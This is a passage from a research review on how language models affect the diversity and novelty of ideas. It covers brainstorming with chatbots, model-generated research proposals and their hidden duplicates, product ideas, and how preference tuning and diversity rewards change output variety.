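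Ideas were also more alike across the people who worked with the chatbot. Some of this is expected, because the human pairs drew on 136 different people, while the others all had a chatbot as their partner. The chatbot's wordiness could also have made its ideas look more alike, as it did in Urban and colleagues' experiment. But when Lai, Beaty and colleagues left out the partner's ideas, people's own ideas were still more varied if they had worked with another person, which neither explanation fully accounts for.

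The chatbot therefore seems to have influenced people's own ideas, as well as adding similar ideas itself. Lai suggests that people may have been less engaged when working with it. They may also have built on its suggestions, as the writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment did. In both groups, ideas became more varied as the session went on, but more so in the human pairs.

*Two-Player Alternate Uses Test* (2026) reports a pilot with 62 people in which originality was statistically equivalent whether the partner was GPT-4 or a human. This is compatible with Lai and Beaty's study, where the clearest difference was in variety, not originality. In the pilot, people who said they had left more of the thinking to their partner were less original, but only when the partner was human. If that holds more widely, someone who lets a chatbot do the thinking may see no drop in originality, and so have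 no reason to suspect that other people are getting similar ideas.

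## Research and product ideas: ratings of novelty against counts of duplicates

A proposal for a research project takes a page or two, and only a specialist can judge it. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had specialists rate such proposals and also counted how often the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repeated itself. The specialists rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts, although about 95% of the ideas it had generated were near-copies of earlier ones. The model dates from June 2024, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

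### How the proposals reached the reviewers

All the proposals concerned prompting, which means wording and structuring requests so that a language model does a task better. Si and colleagues chose seven topics, such as factual accuracy and computer code, and paid 49 researchers to write one proposal each within ten days.

The model first searched for relevant papers, then wrote 4,000 short seed ideas on each topic. Its prompt included the titles of its earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them. A program then compared embeddings and discarded any idea whose cosine similarity to an earlier one was above 0.8, which left about 200 per topic. The model expanded these into full proposals, removed the roughly 1% that seemed infeasible or already published, and ranked the rest through pairwise comparisons. Reviewers received 49 top-ranked proposals, on the same mix of topics as the experts'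 proposals, and 49 that Si had picked by hand from the same pool. Seventeen proposals were in both sets.

All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in one style. This matters because wordiness had inflated the originality scores of models' answers in the tests with everyday objects. In a small check, experts trying to tell the model's proposals from human ones were right only half the time.

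The model's proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words to the experts' 902. The rewriting instructions also forbade changing the names of methods, so one of the model's proposals kept the title "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", while an expert's proposal on the same topic was called "Modular Calibration for Long-form Answers". An unfamiliar name could make a familiar method seem new, but the study did not test this.

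### The ratings

The 79 reviewers, who could search the literature, scored novelty from 1 to 10. A 5 meant the idea differed from existing work, but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant it probably differed enough.

| Average score (1 to 10) | Experts' ideas | Model's ideas, ranked by the model | Model's ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
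| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The difference in novelty was statistically significant in all three of the study's tests, which treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The differences in feasibility could easily be due to chance.

The comparison favoured the model in one way, because its 49 top-ranked proposals came from about 28,000 seed ideas, whereas 37 of the 49 experts thought of their idea on the spot. On average, the experts placed their proposal in the top 43% of their past ideas, so it was roughly typical.

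Reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups, the groups agreed on whether an idea belonged near the top or the bottom only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best judge model matched the reviewers 53.3% of the time. Judge models may be especially poor at judging novelty, since *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews focus less on it than experts' reviews do.

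### Two hundred ideas from four thousand attempts

The number of distinct ideas rose steeply at first, then levelled off near 200, as each new batch contained a smaller share of new ideas than the batches before it. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) ran the same program with only 500 seed ideas per topic and had 138 left after removing duplicates. The two results suggest that more than one in four of the first 500 ideas was new, but only about one in 56 of the next 3,500. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different topics.

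The figure of 200 also depends on the cut-off. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" both have a model consider several answers at once and estimate its uncertainty from their spread. Their similarity was 0.77, so they counted as two ideas. A lower cut-off would merge such pairs but might also merge ideas that share only a topic. No human figure is available for comparison, because nobody collected 4,000 expert ideas on one topic. Experts would repeat one another too, though perhaps less often.

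Reviewers had almost no chance of noticing the repetition because each read only about two of the model's ideas on average, and the program had already removed the duplicates. Even with the duplicates left in, two random ideas on the same topic would match only 0.5% of the time if the model produced 200 distinct ideas equally often.

The novelty score measures how different an idea seems from the published literature, while the duplicate count measures variety within the model's own output.

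### The same ideas after three months of work

An idea can also sound more novel than it proves to be. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned proposal from the earlier study. Experts had written 19 of these proposals and the model 24. The researchers had up to three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers rated the papers without knowing whose idea each one tested.

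| Average score (1 to 10) | Experts' ideas, before → after | Model's ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts' on all four measures. The model's ideas also finished lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, none of these final differences was statistically significant. The model's lead disappeared, but the results don't show that the experts' ideas were better.

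The fall in novelty ratings is surprising because the methods had not changed. Reviewers' opinion of one aspect of an idea may have affected their other scores. In the 2024 study, novelty correlated with the overall score at 0.73, so disappointing results could have lowered the novelty rating too. The finished papers may also have made similarities to earlier work easier to see. Newly published work is a less likely reason, since it would probably have lowered the scores of the experts' ideas as well.

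### Searching for the source

Gupta and Pruthi told 13 experts to assume that each document was plagiarised and to search for its source. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' program, four that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes complete research papers. Experts gave a score of 5 if the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 if a large part of it combined two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the earlier papers whether they agreed.

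The authors confirmed a score of 5 for seven documents (14%) and a score of 4 for five (10%), so 24% were close copies or borrowed heavily. The share was 36% when cases in which the authors could not be reached were included. "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", one of the confirmed copies, described the same approach as a 2023 paper in different terms, replacing "weighted adjacency matrix" with "resonance graph". The reviewers in the 2024 study had given it an average overall score of 6, well above the average of 4.68 for the experts' ideas.

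Experts who expect plagiarism may overestimate it. In four cases the original authors lowered the score by at least two points, and the confirmed figures include these corrections. A bigger limitation is that nobody searched for the sources of human proposals in the same way, so the 24% does not show that the model copied more than people do.

Software was much worse than the experts at finding sources. To test the software, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. They ran 36 of these proposals through OpenScholar, a search tool for scientific papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker.

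| Method | Copies detected |
|---|---|
| Model given the proposal and its source | 89.0% (GPT-4o), 88.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Model with a literature search | 68.5%, 51.3% |
| Model relying on memory | 32.7%, 1.3% |
| OpenScholar | 0% |
| Turnitin | 0% |

The models could usually recognise a copy when given the source, so the main difficulty was finding the source. Every test document was a copy, so these figures do not show how often the tools would flag an original document as a copy. The program that wrote the proposals had already used a literature search of this kind, and the documents that experts later scored 5 had passed that search.

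These results measure novelty relative to the literature, but Gupta and Pruthi also measured variety within the model's output. They compared the titles of about 100 proposals and 100 human papers on each topic. Even after duplicates were removed, the spread of the proposals' embeddings, measured as the average squared distance from their centre, was 76% of the human figure. Titles show only the general direction of a project, so this is weaker evidence than the duplicate count.

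### Products for students

Product ideas are easier to judge because ordinary customers can say whether they would buy the product. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) used 200 ideas that business students had written in 2021 for products aimed at college students and costing up to $50. GPT-4 wrote 100 ideas from the same instructions and another 100 after seeing six successful ideas from earlier classes. About 20 college-age people rated each idea's appeal, and another group rated its novelty.

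| | Students | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to buy (0 to 100) | 40.4 | 46.4 | 49.3 |
| Novelty (0 to 100) | 40.6 | 36.7 | 36.1 |
| Average similarity within the set (cosine) | 0.221 | 0.414 | 0.428 |

GPT-4 supplied 35 of the 40 most appealing ideas. Raters scored its ideas about four points out of 100 lower on novelty than the students', the opposite of the result for research ideas. The results may differ because no program had selected the best product ideas from thousands of candidates. Similarity among GPT-4's ideas was nearly double that among the students', so the ratings of single ideas gave little indication of how much variety was missing.

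Writing style explains little of this. When a model rephrased all 400 ideas, 80% to 90% of the difference in diversity remained. Rewriting the students' ideas in GPT-4's style did not significantly change how many people would buy them.

The missing variety may not always be a loss. The student ideas least like anything GPT-4 proposed tended to appeal less to buyers. But a company needs only one excellent product, and a narrow search could miss it even if most of the ideas it skips are poor.

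People who use a chatbot to develop product ideas can also converge on the same product. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* describes a study by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT, 94% overlapped in concept with others, while Penn Today reports that the ideas from people without ChatGPT were all unique. According to HR Dive, nine of the ChatGPT users independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The shared name is more striking evidence than the 94% figure, because overlap in concept depends on how broadly one defines a concept.

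### How many product ideas does GPT-4 have?

In an earlier study of the same task, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, estimated the size of GPT-4's repertoire by a method that ecologists use to count fish. If someone keeps catching fish and throwing them back, the share they have caught before indicates how many are in the pond. In a simple version, a model with T equally common ideas produces on average

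$$U = T\,(1-e^{-N/T})$$

different ideas in N attempts. In sessions of about 1,200 ideas, 13.8% were repeats, and Meincke and colleagues estimated a total of about 3,700 ideas.

The formula underestimates the total number of distinct ideas when some ideas are much more common than others. It predicts a total of 142 from Gupta and Pruthi's sample, in which 138 of 500 research ideas were distinct, but 4,000 attempts in the earlier study produced about 200. Some of GPT-4's product ideas were also much more common than others. In a sample of about 1,200 from many sessions and prompts, the collapsible laundry hamper and the portable smoothie maker each appeared 30 times.

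The rule for duplicates can count nearly identical ideas as distinct. Meincke and colleagues call a gel seat cushion and a memory-foam seat cushion "almost identical", but their similarity of 0.74 is below the cut-off of 0.8, so they count as two ideas. The product and research studies both used a cut-off of 0.8 but with different embedding models, so their totals of 3,700 and 200 are not comparable.

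### Prompts that help, and prompts that backfire

Meincke and colleagues compared 35 prompts. With the basic request, the average similarity between ideas was 0.377, compared with 0.243 for the students. Telling GPT-4 to think like Steve Jobs lowered it only to 0.368, and giving it a *Harvard Business Review* article on brainstorming raised it to 0.387. The best prompt lowered it to 0.255. With this prompt, GPT-4 first listed 100 titles, then revised them to be bolder and more different from each other, and only then wrote the descriptions. But the prompt ran on a newer version of GPT-4 than most of the others, so its wording may not explain the whole drop. In long sessions, the prompt's advantage over the basic request disappeared after about 750 ideas.

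Terwiesch and colleagues later tested other methods, mostly with GPT-4o. Diversity in the table is 1 minus the average similarity among 100 ideas.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four models' ideas pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas, such as a nursing student on night shifts | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
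| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o working in steps | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with random Shakespeare sonnets | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o, plain request for 100 ideas at a time | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o told twice to make existing ideas bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

The last row is closest to a hundred people each asking a chatbot for one idea. The ideas they get are far more alike than those in one long list from a single request, so someone who asks for 100 ideas and is pleased with their variety will overestimate how varied the ideas are across separate users.

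Asking GPT-4o for bolder products made the set more uniform because it kept adding the same features, especially scents, though each revised product might seem more daring than the original. Very eccentric personas moved the ideas further from the students' ideas, but the new ideas still formed clusters. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompts could make single ideas more novel while different models' solutions remained similar.

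Random personas probably worked because they gave the model a different starting point each time. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated data about people. The model's output reflected more of the differences between individuals when the prompt described each person in enough detail, though it still tended towards the average.

Generating more ideas also improved GPT-4o's coverage of student ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues paired each student idea with the most similar GPT-4o idea. The average similarity of these pairs rose from 0.454 with 100 GPT-4o ideas to 0.522 with 1,000, which they describe as approaching human-level coverage. However, 0.522 is far below the 0.8 that Meincke and colleagues required for a match, so the typical student idea still had no close equivalent.

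### Newer models and real grant proposals

Terwiesch and colleagues conclude that newer models produce more diverse ideas, though the newest model they tested was from February 2025. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek R1 all scored above 0.75, compared with 0.585 for the original GPT-4. But o3-mini, from January 2025, scored only 0.495, partly because it kept proposing desk organisers.

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found the opposite trend. Over three years of model releases, answers to open-ended user queries and to the Alternative Uses Task became significantly less diverse. The findings may conflict because the tasks differ. Patel and colleagues also consider convergence between models, which could increase even if each new model had a wider range of ideas than the last. Neither study isolates the effect of preference tuning,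 so typicality bias is only one possible cause of the repetition.

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) shows that research ideas can draw on a wide range of concepts and still repeat one another. It treats an idea as a combination of concepts and proposes a method for finding coherent combinations that researchers are unlikely to think of. When Claude wrote ideas in batches, it used almost as many concepts as this method (an effective number of 191.7, compared with 198.0). But it reused pairs of concepts more than twice as often, and 81.7% of its ideas had a near-duplicate, compared with 51.3% for the method. Someone who judged the range of Claude's ideas only by the concepts they mentioned would miss most of this difference.

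Real funding applications also show signs of narrowing. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports on a paper published in August 2026 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The paper covers 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards from the US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health between 2021 and 2025. It links the use of language models to more generic ideas that often replicate earlier projects. Applicants chose whether to write with a model's help, so part of the difference may come from who uses these tools.

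## Counting only good outputs: a study that favours tuned models

Most counts of distinct outputs treat useless and good outputs equally, so a base model can look varied simply because it fails in many different ways. In 2025, researchers proposed counting only outputs that meet a minimum standard. By that count, preference-tuned models were more diverse than base models. Their study is the main evidence against the simple view that tuning destroys variety.

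### Thirty-two programs

The researchers call their measure effective semantic diversity:

$$\text{effective semantic diversity}=\frac{\text{number of distinct valid outputs}}{\text{number of all outputs}}$$

They tested it on 108 programming tasks. Each task describes an input, such as a whole number from 1 to 10,000, and asks for a function that takes it, without specifying what the function should do. One program might square the number, and another might count how many times it must be halved to reach 1. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error. Two valid programs count as the same if they give identical results on all the tests, so writing n × n instead of n² doesn't raise the score.

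This rule needs no human rater or judge model, but it is crude. It counts programs that compute n² and n² + 1 as two different outputs, and it treats a pointless calculation as just as valid as a useful one.

Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write 32 programs for one task.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs | 6 | 28 |
| Distinct valid programs | 6 | 14 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 6/32 = 0.19 | 14/32 = 0.44 |
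| Distinct share of the valid programs | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Keeping only the programs that work leaves 14 different kinds from the tuned model and 6 from the base model. But half of the tuned model's valid programs are redundant, while none of the base model's are. The last row is somewhat unfair to the tuned model, because repeats become more likely as the number of valid programs grows. If each of its 14 kinds occurs twice, six of its valid programs picked at random would include 5.4 kinds on average.

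The result also depends on how many programs the user generates. The base model would need about 150 attempts to produce 28 valid programs. If most of those were still distinct, the base model would offer more variety than the tuned model does with 32 attempts.

### Less variety, more usable variety

The study covered the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, including Tulu 2 and Tulu 3, which other developers tuned from the Llama models. Besides the programs, the models wrote stories for 100 prompts. A judge model scored the stories for quality and pairs of stories for similarity, and the researchers weighted the variety by the quality.

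The table shows how preference-tuned models differed from base models, in standard deviations (Cohen's d). In the second row, the results for programs come from a model that compares code.

| | Stories | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording | +1.34 | −0.77 |
| Variety judged by a model, ignoring quality | −4.58 | −2.29 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +1.53 | +1.29 |

These standard deviations describe the spread across models and prompt formats. An effect of −4.58 therefore means that the drop was very large compared with that spread, but it does not measure how much of the variety disappeared.

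In the story results, the second row supports the claim that tuning makes a model's stories more alike, and the third supports the claim that tuned models give users more good, different stories. Both claims can be true because the base models' stories differed more but were much worse.

The programs show the same trade-off. When the researchers compared only valid programs, preference-tuned models produced less variety than models with supervised fine-tuning alone (d = −1.31), and those trained with reinforcement learning produced much less (d = −3.12). Preference-tuned models' valid programs were more repetitive, but these models wrote so many more valid programs that they still produced more distinct ones overall.

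The table gives the study's raw scores on writing tasks for versions of Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt contained no examples. The scales run from 0 to 100.

| Version | Quality | Variety, ignoring quality | Quality-weighted variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Tulu 3, then DPO | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| Tulu 3, then reinforcement learning | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |
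| Meta's own tuned version | 37.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning doubled the weighted score while removing little variety. DPO then halved the variety, but the gain in quality made up for most of the loss. In this case, the benefit over the base model came almost entirely from the supervised stage. On the 100 story prompts, however, the study reports a clear advantage for preference tuning over supervised fine-tuning (d = 1.54). The advantage was smaller in follow-up tests with ten prompts each (d = 0.62 for stories, 0.49 for argumentative essays and 0.15 for brainstorming), and the brainstorming result could easily be due to chance.

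Meta's own tuned version scored below the base model, so the improvement depends on how developers tune a model. But the quality score of Meta's version is suspiciously low for a chat model, and the set-up may have disadvantaged it.

### How much the score depends on quality

In one version of the score, the researchers multiplied the judged variety of two stories by the quality of each. Because quality counts twice, a model that halves its variety but doubles the quality of its stories still doubles its score (0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2). Another reasonable formula could give quality less weight, which would shrink the tuned models' advantage.

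The quality scores are also less objective for stories than for programs. In the follow-up tests, the judge scored creative writing partly on originality and avoiding clichés, so the quality score already included some credit for novelty. But the judge scored each story separately, so repeating a plot across stories did not lower the scores. The judge may also prefer the polished style of tuned models. Quality also biases people's ratings of variety, but researchers try to remove that bias, whereas this study makes quality part of its definition of diversity.

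A score based on pairs also needs a rule for pairs in which only one output is valid. For programs, the study's appendix scores such a pair 0. For stories, one of its printed formulas checks the quality of only the first story, so a good story and a bad one can count as two different good stories. Counting mixed pairs as different can reward a model for invalid outputs. If a model writes the same valid program 16 times and the same broken one 16 times, 256 of the 496 possible pairs contain one of each, so the model would score 0.52 if all of these counted as different. Dividing the number of distinct valid programs by the number of outputs gives 1/32, or 0.03.

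The study's biggest limitation is its choice of models. The base models date from 2023 and 2024, and most of their responses to these prompts were poor, so tuning had a lot of room to improve quality. The final Tulu 3 model already scored above 90 for quality. When nearly every output is good, further tuning can raise effective diversity only by adding variety, and any additional repetition lowers the score. Current chatbots seldom write simple functions that crash, so the result is a poor guide to how tuning affects them.

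Weighting by quality matters when comparing models of different sizes. In the 2025 study, larger models generally had higher effective diversity than smaller ones. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), which did not weight by quality, asked base and instruction-tuned models of several sizes for stories that begin "Once upon a time" and labelled what each story was about. The tuned models' stories were much less varied in content than the base models', and they generally became less varied as the models grew. Both findings can be true if larger models write better stories about fewer subjects.

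### More words, fewer ideas

In the stories, diversity of wording and diversity of content moved in opposite directions, and other researchers have found the same. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on prompts from a Reddit writing forum. The tuned models used more varied words, but their sentence structures and meanings were less varied. In one of the models, OLMo, supervised fine-tuning changed little, while DPO increased the variety of words and reduced the variety of sentence structures.

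Guo and colleagues collected only one story per prompt, so they measured how much stories from different prompts resemble each other. That makes the loss of variety in meaning more striking, because different prompts should make the stories differ. But their results do not show how often a model would repeat itself if many people sent the same prompt.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) helps explain how a model can vary its words while repeating its content. It drew 100 continuations of the same prompt from base models and from models tuned on human feedback, and adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model produced similar numbers of different n-grams. Even so, on average, a quarter of the tuned models' continuations had a run of 25 words in common, about the length of a sentence. The tuned models seemed to follow a fixed outline and vary the text between its main points. A score for the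 whole text averages over the fixed and varied parts, so it does not reveal the outline.

The variety of wording does not always rise, though. It fell for programs in the 2025 study and in the Reddit conversations that *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* examined. The choice of measure may partly explain this. That paper used Self-BLEU, which reflects shared phrases, while Guo and colleagues measured how many different words and short phrases appeared in all the stories together. A model that has a large vocabulary but often repeats a few sentences could do well on Guo and colleagues' measure and badly on Self-BLEU.

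*Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) provides more evidence that wording and content can vary independently. It tested hybrids that take their first layers from a tuned model and the rest from its base model. As the share of tuned layers grew, the variety of meaning generally moved from the base model's level towards the tuned model's. The variety of wording did not follow this pattern, and on many tasks some hybrids had more varied wording than either original model. Almost all the hybrids were more varied in meaning than the tuned model, so merging may recover some of the lost content.

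Preference tuning does not always reduce the variety of content either. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise Reddit posts and then tested it on news articles. When all the training used Reddit posts, the semantic diversity of the summaries was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, but only 0.24 after DPO and 0.21 after PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. When the supervised fine-tuning used news articles, diversity was 0.30 before preference tuning and 0.30 or 0.31 after it, with all five methods. When the training targets were summaries written by a model, diversity was only 0.07 after supervised fine-tuning but 0.22 after PPO. The effect of preference tuning therefore depends partly on how much variety remains after the earlier training.

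*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) also found that tuned models vary less in meaning overall. But as word choice became less predictable, variation in meaning increased more steeply in tuned models than in base models. The slope was 3.15 times as large with one way of computing embeddings and 4.60 times as large with another. One interpretation is that more of a base model's randomness goes into differences that don't affect the meaning.

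### Essays in the same style

Stylistic diversity sometimes falls more than diversity of meaning. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics, using one embedding model trained to represent meaning and another trained to represent style.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning: Vendi score | 89.0 | 83.8 |
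| Meaning: mean pairwise distance | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Style: Vendi score | 3.3 | 1.57 |
| Style: mean pairwise distance | 0.348 | 0.089 |

The models' essays were nearly as varied in meaning as the human essays, but their average distance in style was about a quarter of that between the human essays. The meaning and style scores come from different embedding models, so scores can be compared only within a row, between people and language models. As with the Reddit stories that models rewrote, a reader who judged the range of ideas by the style would underestimate it.

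The result for meaning is weak evidence that the models' arguments varied, however, because the essays covered many topics. Two essays on different topics are far apart in meaning even if each makes the most obvious argument. The models could have repeated the same few arguments within each topic with little effect on the score. To detect that, researchers would have to compare essays on the same topic, as Padmakumar and He did when they counted key points. The comparison behind this result also cannot show what tuning contributed, because it did not include the models' base versions.

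### Does tuning make text more novel?

Researchers also disagree about whether tuned models copy more from existing text. One way to test this is to count how many n-grams in a model's output do not appear in a large reference collection. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the base model OLMo-7B with its tuned version on 250 prompts for each of three tasks, and used GPT-4o to score the quality of the outputs.

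| Task | Unseen 5-grams, base → tuned | Quality (0 to 1), base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a story | 37.4% → 42.2% | 0.77 → 0.85 |
| Writing a line of poetry | 41.3% → 70.5% | 0.39 → 0.62 |
| Solving a problem with everyday objects | 52.0% → 55.9% | 0.46 → 0.62 |

The tuned model did better on both measures in every task. But *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) found the opposite with a similar measure, the Creativity Index. This index adds up the share of a text that has no match in the reference collection, for sequences of increasing length. In passages written as parts of novels, it fell by an average of 30.1% after tuning on human feedback, but by only 8.9% when close paraphrases also counted as matches. This suggests that the tuned models mainly used more stock phrases, and that their content became only slightly less original.

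Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the conflict arises from the reference collections. They searched the data the model had learned from, while *AI as Humanity's Salieri* searched 900 million web documents. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because their collection included the tuning data. Any phrase the tuned model had picked up there counted against it, yet it still came out ahead of the base model. The tasks may matter more, since a single line of poetry written to detailed instructions leaves less room for stock phrases than several paragraphs of a novel. Padmakumar and colleagues also tested only one pair of base and tuned models, and their largest gain was on the poetry task, whose format closely matched the tuning data.

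Whoever is right, novelty of this kind differs from diversity, since a model could give everyone the same poem full of new phrases. Unseen phrases are also weak evidence of creativity. For *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), expert writers closely read passages by people and by models and made 8,618 judgments of individual expressions. They judged only about 9% of the expressions in the most novel quarter to be creative. More novel phrasing also tended to fit its context less well in text from open models, though not in human text.

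Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compared meanings instead of phrases. For each output from the small SmolLM models, they searched the pretraining data for the passage closest in meaning. To avoid counting nonsense as novel, they included only correct answers to questions and maths problems, and only rewritten texts that overlapped enough with a reference version. The outputs of instruction-tuned models were generally further from the pretraining data than those of base models, most clearly in the newer SmolLM2 family.

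This result has the same weakness as effective semantic diversity, because it relies on a filter to remove bad outputs. In one example that Davydov and colleagues print, the question is what happens if you swallow gum. The base model answered that it is not harmful, and the tuned model warned that it can block the digestive system. The reference answer is that gum passes through. Both models' answers counted as correct, and the tuned model's was much more novel. If the filter often accepts such answers, some of the measured gain in novelty may come from mistakes.

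## Training on a diversity score: maths solutions that look different

A program can check the final answer to a maths problem, which makes it easy to exclude bad outputs from a count. Many problems can also be solved in several ways. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used such problems in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* to study what a model learns when its training reward includes a diversity score. In the clearest cases, the solutions stayed varied in wording and equations while the number of approaches fell.

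This study uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the main reward comes from checking the final answer rather than from human preferences. The results therefore show how a model responds to an extra reward for variety, not what preference tuning does to it. Developers could add such a reward to either kind of training.

### When two solutions share an approach

Lee and colleagues count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), the way they set up the problem (such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly), or their viewpoint (such as coordinates or classical geometry). Differences in wording, notation or layout do not count.

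One of their problems gives a triangle with AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15, and asks for the length of the line CD that bisects the angle at C. The study prints six solutions by one model that reach the right answer, 4√10. In all six, the model works out that D divides AB into lengths of 5 and 4. It then uses a standard formula for the length of an angle bisector in four solutions, Stewart's theorem in one and the law of cosines in one. The four that share a formula still look different, and one has its steps arranged as bullet points under headings. In two of the four, the model also names the wrong corner as the right angle, but these solutions still count as correct because the check covers only the final answer.

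To see whether people could apply the definition, Lee and colleagues had 17 people with engineering-related degrees label 80 pairs of solutions to 20 problems, with two labels per pair. The labels matched for 64 pairs (80%), while guessing would have produced matches for about half. The researchers chose the label for the other 16. Agreement was 91% on algebra problems but only 67% on geometry and on counting and probability, so the line between two approaches is not always clear.

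Measures of wording and embedding distance often contradicted these labels. One reason is that correct solutions to a problem share a lot of setup, such as restated conditions and the same first steps. In a typical problem, the average word of a solution appeared in about 61% of the correct solutions. On problems with more overlap than that, the measures were much worse at distinguishing pairs of solutions that used the same approach from pairs that used different ones.

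Paraphrasing causes the opposite error. Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. These local changes pushed two solutions with the same approach further apart than unedited solutions with different approaches.

They then tested five measures, including two designed for maths, on sets of four solutions. The measures could usually distinguish a set with one approach from a set with two, but were much less reliable at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. Such scores can show that a model always solves a problem the same way, but they are a poor guide to whether training has added or removed an approach.

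### The number of approaches in 16 solutions

For larger tests, a judge model, GPT-5.2, grouped correct solutions by approach. It agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs, and differed on only two of the 64 pairs where both people had agreed. It must therefore have matched the researchers' decision on only six of the 16 disputed pairs, so it is reliable for clear cases but not for borderline ones.

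Lee and colleagues limited the test to problems for which GPT-5.2 could propose at least three distinct approaches that a small model could carry out. They drew 64 solutions per problem from each trained model and kept the correct ones. If there are M correct solutions and approach i accounts for n_i of them, the expected number of approaches among 16 correct solutions is

$$\sum_i\left(1-\frac{\binom{M-n_i}{16}}{\binom{M}{16}}\right)$$

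The fraction is the chance that 16 randomly chosen solutions all miss approach i. Suppose that all 64 solutions are correct and that three approaches account for 56, 6 and 2 of them. The expected number of approaches among the 16 is 1 + 0.84 + 0.44 = 2.28. If training changes the split to 60, 3 and 1, the number falls to 1 + 0.58 + 0.25 = 1.83. The score can therefore fall because some approaches have become rarer, even though the model still uses all of them.

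### Three rewards for variety

Lee and colleagues compared ordinary training, which used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), with three versions that add a diversity reward.

The first is DQO, from *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025). It scores the diversity of a group of answers by arranging the similarities between their embeddings in a table and computing the table's determinant. For two answers whose embeddings have cosine similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is 0 for identical answers and 1 for unrelated ones. For larger groups, it is the squared volume of the shape the embeddings span. This volume is close to zero if any two answers are nearly the same, whereas an average distance can stay high when the answers form two tight clusters far apart.

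This kind of reward can increase content diversity when the content makes up most of the answer. Chen and colleagues trained models to recommend a city with a short reason, then drew 100 answers from each. After ordinary training, the model chose Tokyo 97 times and New York three times, an effective number of 1.1 cities. The effective number was 3.0 with average distance as the reward and 4.6 with the determinant. A maths solution has far more text that can change while the idea stays the same.

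The other two rewards are versions of DIVER, which Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. The text version rewards a solution for low average BLEU similarity to the others in its group. The equation version rewards a solution for the share of its equations that appear in no other solution. A model can raise the text score by rewording and the equation score by writing out intermediate steps that the other solutions skip.

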